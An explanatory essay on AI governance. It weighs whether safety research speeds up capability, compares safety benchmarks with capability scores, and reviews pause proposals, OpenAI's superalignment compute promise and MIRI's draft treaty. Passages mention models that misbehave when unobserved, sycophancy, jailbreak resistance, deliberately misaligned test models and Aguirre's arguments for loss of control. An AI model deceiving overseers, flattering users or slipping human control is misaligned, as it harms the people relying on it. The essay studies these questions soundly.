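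Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it also limits his argument that others would have done the work, because getting the method a few years early brings forward both the safety research and the products that build on it.

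He conceded that the early start had helped safety less than he had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results with fairly small language models, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed human feedback. Jan Leike, his co-author on the 2017 work, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he did not think human feedback would scale to the systems that most worried him. By both men's accounts, the commercial benefit had already arrived, but much of the hoped-for safety benefit depended on later methods.

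### Interpretability and new model designs

People outside the safety field made the capability gains that came from interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes it as useful for pure science and as a possible way to anticipate safety problems in more powerful models.

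Much of this research concerns the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Transformers use an operation called attention to compare each fragment of text with earlier ones. Interpretability researchers found that transformers often find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and copy what followed it. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that this copying explains most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

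Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Designs that needed less computation existed but were worse at language, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the interpretability work to find out why. The paper tested small models on two toy tasks. In the first, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. In the second, it was given letters paired with numbers and had to recall the number that went with a given letter.

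| Design | Recall after a marker (%) | Recall of pairs (%) | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
| S4D (cheaper design) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (cheaper design) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the designs that needed less compute than the transformer were bad at recalling what followed an earlier piece of text and at comparing distant pieces. They built H3 to do both, and it predicted text almost as well as the transformer. A hybrid that kept two layers of attention did better than the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6 (lower perplexity means better prediction). Larger hybrids could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

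*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) continued this work, also using tasks from interpretability research. Its design needed 20 percent less training compute to match a transformer of 335 million parameters. On passages of 64,000 tokens, its central operation ran 100 times as fast as well-optimised attention. *Zoology* (2023) calls the practice of using interpretability findings to design models "mechanistic design".

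These papers confirm that capability researchers used interpretability findings, but not that they needed them. According to *Zoology*, researchers had been testing neural networks on similar recall tasks since at least 2014, and a network designed for this kind of memory dates from 1982. Interpretability gave engineers a reason to think that recall was important for language, but they might have reached the same conclusion without it. The new models were also far smaller than GPT-3, so these experiments are not evidence that the most capable models improved.

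This kind of spillover would be harder to regulate than InstructGPT's. An inspector could have seen from OpenAI's own results that human feedback improved the product, but the original interpretability research did not produce a better model. The gain appeared later, in the work of outside researchers who had read it. Secrecy like MIRI's would have prevented this, but it would also have kept the findings from other safety researchers.

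### Should safety research stop too?

By 2024, some people in the field were arguing from such cases that progress in alignment almost always brings advanced AI closer, because companies immediately use it to improve their products and the tools their staff use to build the next model. An obedient model will help a user who wants to build an unsafe one. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. A truthful model gives reliable answers to everyone, including people with dangerous projects.

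On this view, whether a technical advance makes people safer depends on who receives it and what they do with it. This gives researchers a reason to think about who will use their work, but not necessarily a reason to stop doing it. Faster progress might be safer if a delay would let unused chips accumulate.

Others concluded that safety research should stop, or at least that its results should be kept secret. They argued that current AI systems fail in obvious and manageable ways, and that safety researchers who fix these failures do free work for the developers and spare them from public anger. The developers would then build stronger systems sooner, and the remaining failures would be the ones people can't anticipate.

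The last step is doubtful because a system can have obvious and hidden failures at the same time, so leaving the obvious ones unfixed doesn't prevent the hidden ones. Developers also might not slow down if their products were less reliable. They might invest even more in capability to make up for it.

Critics of stopping this safety research also pointed out how few safety researchers there were compared with capability researchers. Suppose that more than ten people work on capability for each person working on safety, and that they are equally talented. If all the safety researchers switched to capability research, capability progress would speed up by less than 10 percent, and accidental spillover from safety work should speed it up even less. But stopping safety research would end all progress on safety. This argument is strong for the average safety project but weaker for exceptional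 ones, because a few projects may produce most of the spillover, and human feedback may well have been one of them.

Some commenters proposed a more useful test: whether a project speeds up working alignment by more time than it speeds up dangerous AI. Suppose alignment methods are 20 years away and dangerous AI is 10 years away. A project that brings the methods a year closer and the danger a month closer reduces the gap from 10 years to 9 years and 1 month. Eleven such projects would close it. If each project brought both a year closer, the gap would stay at 10 years however many projects were done.

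This test rules out some safety research but not all of it. Applying it requires estimates of two dates that nobody knows. Christiano's and his critic's estimates of the effect of an existing product differed by more than a factor of four, and the effect of a proposed project would be harder to judge. One suggestion was to concentrate on problems that appear only in more powerful systems, since solving them has little commercial value today. But researchers don't know exactly what those problems are and may need more powerful systems to find out.

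The argument for stopping safety research assumes that capability research will continue. Under the safety-only proposal, developers could not use safety findings to build more capable models during the halt, so most of the argument would no longer apply. The remaining worries would be that secret projects might use the findings, and that developers would have a stock of unused ideas to apply when the halt ended.

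### Classifying research by its method

If the effects of research are so hard to predict, it may be a mistake to start by classifying research by its effects. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful words for describing AI systems but confusing ones for describing research. Important discoveries tend to connect fields in unexpected ways. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that apply to everything on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life.

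Scalable oversight, one of Ngo's modern examples, covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. These methods can catch misbehaviour, but can also produce better training data. In one experiment he cites, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. Interpretability can likewise help engineers draw out abilities that a model would not otherwise use.

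Ngo adds that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good, and that the harder someone thinks alignment is, the more existing research they consider useless or harmful. He also thinks most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capability research in his sense, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to generalise. Head counts like the one above therefore exaggerate the imbalance if they count everyone in machine learning as a capability researcher.

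He proposes classifying research by two features of its method. One is whether it studies average performance or the rare worst cases, such as misbehaviour that a model shows only when it expects nobody to notice. The other is whether it aims to make something work, to describe how models behave, or to understand the thinking inside them. Ngo places some typical fields as follows:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
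|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling up models | Human feedback | Resistance to inputs designed to cause failure |
| Science of behaviour | Study of training algorithms | Scalable oversight | AI control, which limits the harm an untrustworthy model can do |
| Science of cognition | Interpretability of individual concepts | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems |

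By this definition, work near the bottom right is alignment research and work near the top left is capability research. Human feedback falls between them, which fits its history. A reply to Ngo suggests further criteria, including whether a theory is mathematically precise and whether it covers the human as well as the AI. The reason given for the second is that people are often confused about their own preferences, so a theory of the AI alone is not enough to align the two.

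People can apply Ngo's criteria to the research itself, without asking what the researcher is trying to achieve. If the researcher's aim decided what counts as alignment research, a company that trains a frontier model to study its safety would qualify, while a scientist who works out how neural networks think purely from curiosity would not.

They predict spillover less well. The H3 paper drew on mechanistic interpretability, which is near the alignment corner of the table. Agent foundations is in the corner itself, and MIRI kept that research secret for fear of advancing capabilities. Ngo is mainly advising researchers on what to work on, and he calls the exact placement of each field subjective. His table is reasonable for that purpose, but it would make a poor list of exemptions from a ban.

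### Comparing safety scores with capability scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues thought the field had relied too much on verbal arguments, and in *Safetywashing* (2024) they tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. Hendrycks, a co-author, had recommended in 2022 that researchers measure both effects. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

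Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models and twelve capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. They call this sum the capabilities score. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

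Next, they ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, reversing the results on some benchmarks so that higher always meant safer. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100 percent if the two orders are the same, zero if there is no relation, and −100 percent if one order is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison using training compute instead of the score, for the models whose compute they could estimate.

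For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. The math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 percent as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
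| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in oversight research) | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| ANLI | Solves language problems that fooled earlier models | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions (used in oversight research) | 77.7 | 77.2 |
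| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and distracting text | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Copes with stronger attacks of the same kind | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4 | −9.2 |
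| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3 | −17.5 |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1 | −83.0 |
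| WMDP, cyber | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0 | −85.7 |
| WMDP, biological | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general capability. These include MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which test roughly what human feedback trains a model to do.

Measures with similar names can give opposite results. More capable models know more about ethics, but they do not behave better in the text games and are more likely to flatter the user. They also cope better with typos, but not with jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers have to test whether a benchmark is separate from capability instead of relying on a plausible argument.

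The choice of formula can also tie a safety measure to capability. Calibration ought to be separate from accuracy, but in language models one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. Another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. If one model is right 90 percent of the time and always gives its confidence as 90 percent, and another is right 60 percent of the time and always gives its confidence as 60 percent, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score also includes a penalty for uncertainty, equal to *p*(1 − *p*) for a confidence of *p*. The penalty is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

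### What a correlation says about separating the two

A high correlation between a safety score and general capability shows that ordinary progress has tended to raise the score. This is a good reason to distrust a company that offers the score as proof of special attention to safety. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for this kind of reporting. The company used a version of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure, although that version had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability and the test's creators had included it only as a comparison.

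But the correlation compares finished models with each other, and anyone enforcing a restriction would have to judge research projects. A project can improve calibration in one fixed model without making it more accurate, even if the Brier score rises with accuracy across models. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that a safety project will have much spillover, and a low one doesn't rule it out, since a method for resisting jailbreaks could contain an idea that also makes training cheaper. The study leaves out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks, so it could not have detected the spillover that led to H3.

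Negative correlations also need careful interpretation. Models that know less get higher safety scores on the weapons tests, so it is unsurprising that more capable models do worse. The result shows that greater capability is no substitute for safety work on misuse, but not that researchers can remove the dangerous knowledge without damaging related abilities, such as answering ordinary questions about biology.

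The exact figures are also uncertain. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33 percent is compatible with a true value from about zero to above 60 percent by the usual formula, and the models are not fully independent because several come from the same developers. This uncertainty would not overturn the strongest positive and negative results, but it makes the dividing line at 40 percent rough. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationships can change. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI once measured something distinct from capability but stopped doing so as models improved.

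Ren and colleagues also conclude more broadly that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research and that measurement should replace it. Their result is a strong criticism of current alignment benchmarks but a much weaker one of the theory. Alignment theorists worry about systems that understand what people want and do something else, and a test of which chatbot answer people prefer barely addresses that worry. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks may miss such cases.

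Developers and legislators began drafting restrictions in 2026. For that purpose, the method is most useful for checking claims about finished models, and it can't be used to decide in advance which experiments to allow. The advice that follows from it would also change if capability research stopped. Ren and colleagues tell safety researchers to work on problems that will persist in bigger models and leave those that bigger models will probably solve. During a halt there would be no bigger models, so safety researchers would have to solve those problems too, such as models repeating common misconceptions, and some of the best methods for doing so would make existing models more capable.

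## 2023 and 2024: calls to refocus research on safety, and how developers answered

Most of the people who called for restrictions in 2023 proposed limiting the size of training runs, whatever the runs were for, instead of trying to separate safety research from capability research. They usually took as their reference point GPT-4, a much more capable model than its predecessors, which OpenAI released in March of that year.

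### The pause letter

The best-known call is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that staff at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, wrote with advice from AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

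The letter proposed a mild version of a pause. Developers could keep selling their products and continue capability research, as long as nobody trained a system beyond GPT-4. The letter also calls for research to be "refocused" on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". This is easy to mistake for the safety-only proposal, but a more accurate model is also a more capable one. Two days after the letter became public, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market.

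Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the institute suggested a threshold of training compute. Critics also worried that other countries would catch up. The institute answered that six months was too short for that, though it also expected the governance work it wanted to take longer. It hoped a pause would at least build political will for the rest of that work.

### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

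Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on the day the letter became public that a six-month moratorium was better than none. But he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long as the more than 60 years the field had needed to reach its current capabilities. He also warned that researchers would get only one attempt, and that a company might cross the critical threshold without noticing.

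Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop new large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. Under his plan, they would shut down large chip clusters, track every AI chip sold, and set a ceiling on training compute that fell as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. After some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

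Yudkowsky's plan is in some ways stricter than the safety-only proposal. Without large clusters, safety researchers could not run big experiments, and companies would struggle to serve their customers. The only exception he considered was for AI trained purely on problems in biology, which is a useful application rather than safety research, and he was ready to drop even that if it complicated matters. The plan is looser in another way, because anyone could keep looking for better algorithms below the ceiling on computing power. The ceiling would therefore have to keep falling.

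### An appeal to individual researchers

MIRI's Nate Soares signed the letter. In May 2023 he also published *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, which he had drafted before the letter appeared. It is addressed to researchers and makes no demands on governments. Soares asked those who deliberately push the frontier to stop until people understood what they were building. He suggested that they try to find out why modern AI works so well, together with colleagues who promise not to use the findings to advance capabilities.

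Soares's request exempts alignment researchers whose work also advances capabilities somewhat, even when he would have judged the tradeoff differently. One reader objected that everyone who saw the post would count themselves as exempt. Soares had already acknowledged that some people would rationalise this way, but he thought the request was still worth making because many others were openly advancing capabilities.

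Another reader, who was struggling to find a job in AI safety, asked whether the request covered website work at OpenAI, engineering at a company behind the frontier, or a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI. Someone answered that building applications of existing AI was fine, but website or infrastructure work for a company advancing the frontier was not. A third reader suggested that alignment organisations should hire as many people as possible to keep them out of capability research. Someone replied that this would give people a reason to threaten to do capability research.

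Of the 2023 calls, Soares's comes closest to the safety-only proposal on research. But it relies on individual conscience, and he did not ask companies to stop selling anything. A researcher who resigns may also be easy to replace, a much smaller problem for a rule that binds every company.

### A lasting limit on compute

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, wanted a restriction that would outlast the letter's six months. In *Close the Gates* (2023), he argues against building general-purpose AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, "Not now, perhaps not ever." The September 2024 version gives example limits of 10²⁶ FLOP for training a model and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running one. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the first limit would still allow about five times as much. The second limit is meant to keep systems from working too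 fast for people to supervise. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to keep up with a person reading and writing.

The US government would start by asking companies to halt any training run above the limit. Chip makers would then have to build in a lock, so that a cluster fast enough to reach the second limit would need regular permission from a remote custodian, possibly the manufacturer, to continue computing. Later, a United Nations agency would receive the same reports and could refuse permission. The custodian would see how much computing a cluster did, but not the data or the models. Nobody would therefore have to distinguish safety research from capability research, but the system also could not exempt a large safety experiment.

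Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limits. Aguirre cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose models improved as quickly, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁵ after two and a half years and 10²⁴ after five. Aguirre concedes that a fixed limit would not be useful for long at that rate, and his proposal would let the agency lower it. But he also expects companies to respond to the limits by making permitted models better and more specialised, which he welcomes, so the limits would encourage some of the research that would force the agency to lower them.

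Finishing the safety research might not end the restriction either. Aguirre gives four reasons to expect people to lose control of superhuman AI. First, nobody knows how to align it. Second, an AI that reliably did good would have to refuse harmful orders, so people would not really be in charge. Third, an obedient AI that worked a hundred times faster than its owner would end up making the decisions, with the owner only approving them. Fourth, rival governments would see a controllable superhuman AI as a threat to their existence and would try to steal or destroy it. Better alignment methods would not solve the last two problems. People who accept all four reasons should therefore prefer a lasting limit to the safety-only proposal, which ends when the technical problems are solved.

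None of these calls is the full safety-only proposal:

| Call | What would stop | For how long | Safety research | Existing products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Continues on existing models | Stay on sale |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | Large training runs and clusters | Indefinitely | Continues at small scale | Lose the clusters they run on |
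| *Request* | Deliberate work on the capability frontier, if researchers agree | Until people understand what they are building | Continues, even with spillover | Not mentioned |
| Aguirre | Training and running models above the limits | Indefinitely | Continues below the limits | Stay on sale |

### Many signatures and no pause

The pause letter had more than 1,100 signers when Fortune (2023) reported on its release, and 27,565 by early May. The signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, and three researchers at DeepMind. The institute's list of prominent signers included nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, although more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the milder letter of 2026.

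The number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause. Someone added false names before the institute tightened its checks, and the institute acknowledged that some real signers did not agree with everything in the letter. Fewer people would have supported the much stronger plans of Yudkowsky or Aguirre.

No leading developer announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. Six months without a larger training run might therefore have done the company little harm, and outsiders would have struggled to tell a pause from the ordinary gap between models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*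 (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to.

Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, by July 2023. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* covered its launch, and Aguirre lists it among the firms founded to build artificial general intelligence. A person can want everyone to stop and still prefer competing to being the only one who stops, so starting xAI was not necessarily hypocritical. In Grace's version of the arms race, each player likewise does best by copying the other. The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies were in this position and would welcome a pause that applied to all of them. The letter provided no way to test this belief, because it did not bind anyone.

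### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI responded to worries about superintelligence by promising more safety research without reducing capability research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), it announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

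They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale. To train it on work that people can't easily judge, they would have other AI systems help with the judging. They would check the system by automatically searching its behaviour and internal workings for problems. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether their methods detected the misalignment. In his earlier TIME article, Yudkowsky had attacked the idea of having AI do the alignment work. Shapira responded to the announcement with *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

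OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used on the problem over four years. The Center for AI Safety described the team as having 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, which would be more if the company kept buying chips. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and doubled this every year, 20 units a year would be 20 percent of its compute in the first year but 2.5 percent in the fourth. If the promise meant 20 units in total, or five a year, the share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

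The staff did not know which version applied either. According to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the company never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or almost nothing until the last year.

### Whether OpenAI delivered the compute

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

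About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it got a much smaller amount in the ordinary quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but their accounts agreed on the main point and Leike's public complaint supports them.

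Five senators wrote to OpenAI that summer to ask whether it planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold it over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman described the promise in a post as at least 20 percent for safety efforts "across the entire company" (quoted in NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, 2024).

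The original announcement partly supports Altman. OpenAI had called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the team's budget does not prove that the company broke its promise. But the 20 percent was for aligning superintelligence, and the announcement listed work on the safety of current models as additional. Altman's version could include both, and perhaps even the safety monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026, which by Constantin's account adds about 20 percent to compute use. A company that counted such monitoring could reach its target without doing any more safety research.

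OpenAI's promise had no agreed method of calculation, no yearly schedule and no outside auditor, so the team had to compete for chips with the rest of the company. It had little protection beyond the influence of Sutskever, its strongest advocate, who never returned to work after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage got worse after that, although another said it had existed from the beginning.

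OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research arm, and Holmes was open to the change in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Safety researchers who work alongside model developers may find it easier to influence a new model. But their compute is then harder to count separately, so it is harder to check whether they get the share they were promised.

The dispute is good evidence that a company can make a prominent promise about safety compute without giving outsiders any way to verify it. It is much weaker evidence about reservations of compute backed by published accounts or legal penalties, which OpenAI's promise did not have. One company's experience, in a year when its board tried to dismiss its chief executive, also cannot establish how often such promises fail. Even if OpenAI had delivered all the promised compute, it could have expanded capability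 research as fast as it liked, because the promise set a minimum for safety research but did not limit other research.

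## 2025: a draft treaty that would restrict AI research

The 2023 calls left most practical details open. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that would restrict AI development, with numerical limits, inspectors and penalties. A much shorter public statement had come out a few weeks earlier.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". One signer explained in Asia Times that the signers wanted a ban, whereas the 2023 letter had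 asked for a temporary pause.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as a signer.

Only the first condition concerns safety. Even if researchers solved alignment, the public could still refuse superintelligence, so this ban could last longer than a safety-only halt. It is also much narrower, because the signers did not ask anyone to stop selling AI or improving models that fall short of superintelligence. They did not explain how to tell when ordinary capability research becomes work on superintelligence, which anyone drafting a law would have to settle.

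### Training and chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team propose an agreement that relies mainly on limiting training compute. MIRI explains in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals, and that its staff are not policy experts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

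The AI Futures Project later named a halt of this kind "Plan S". It prefers its own Plan A, which would slow AI research and delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *AI 2040* describes both plans, and in the discussion of that work, one team member calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

The draft has these limits on training:

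| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Needs no permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the largest run these limits would permit. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were free to download. Governments could not take those back, so the last rule is meant to limit how much people can improve them.

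For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. Either country's inspectors could refuse to allow the run.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep their chips in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which makes a secret training run on so few chips impractical. But they would pass the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days, so a small group could break that rule without owning enough chips to be subject to inspection.

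Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would watch with cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to verify it. They could also require slow connections between chips, which, with 2025 methods, would let a company serve customers but not train a large model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Governments would also monitor chip factories and could limit how many chips they made.

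### Research

A compute limit alone would gradually lose its effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than three years a permitted run could achieve what now takes 20 times as much compute. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress.

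The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute required
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which is banned. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

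The draft treaty has no general exemption for safety research. Like Larsen and Dean, Scher and colleagues would restrict research according to its results, so an interpretability project would be legal unless it materially advanced AI toward superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. The international body could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations, among other purposes.

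InstructGPT shows how much would depend on that body's judgment. Its reinforcement learning run took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is too little to require permission, so only the research rules could have stopped it. Before ChatGPT showed the method's commercial value, officials would have had to decide whether a method that made models far more useful, but not much better at standard tests, was a significant step toward superintelligence.

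### Who decides and who enforces

An Executive Council would be in charge and would act by consensus. At first, its only members would be the US and China. A technical body would do the daily work, subject to either country's veto. In an emergency, the head of this body could change the compute limits or the list of restricted research for up to thirty days.

A government that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council approved it by consensus, the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision. The consensus rule apparently means that the US or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries would also use their own intelligence services. The draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

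Enforcement would normally start with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb facilities working toward superintelligence, even in a country that never signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. A member could leave only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters. The threat of sanctions and attack might be enough against a small country, but between the US and China it would carry a risk of war that the promise not to retaliate might do little to reduce.

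### Comparison with the safety-only proposal

| | Draft treaty | Safety-only proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Small and medium runs continue; large ones stop | No training to make AI more capable |
| Capability research | Stops where it leads toward superintelligence; continues for specific applications | Stops |
| Safety research | Continues unless it has a forbidden effect | Continues |
| Chips | Large clusters under inspection; no better designs | No particular rule |
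| Existing products | Stay on sale | Sales stop |
| Decisions | US and China, by consensus | Left open |
| End of the restriction | When the danger has passed, as governments judge it | When researchers have solved the safety problems |

The two proposals differ most on commercial use. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they treat continued access to chips as a reason for countries to join the treaty. The treaty could be the stricter of the two for safety researchers, because some of their work would need official permission and some might be illegal.

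Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the restriction until there is an alignment field with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global supervision. They think this could take decades.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns against very high standards of this kind because other catastrophes remain possible during the wait. Carlsmith also discusses an analysis by Bostrom that considers only people alive today and supports a delay of a few years at most once developers have built the most advanced systems they can make safe. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and would accept a longer delay.

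### Would a halt hand the lead to a rival?

A country that restricts its own AI research may fall behind one that does not. In the US, people who raise this objection usually have China in mind. They fear that an authoritarian government with the best AI could gain permanent military and economic dominance.

Scher and colleagues agree that the US would achieve little by halting alone. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement.

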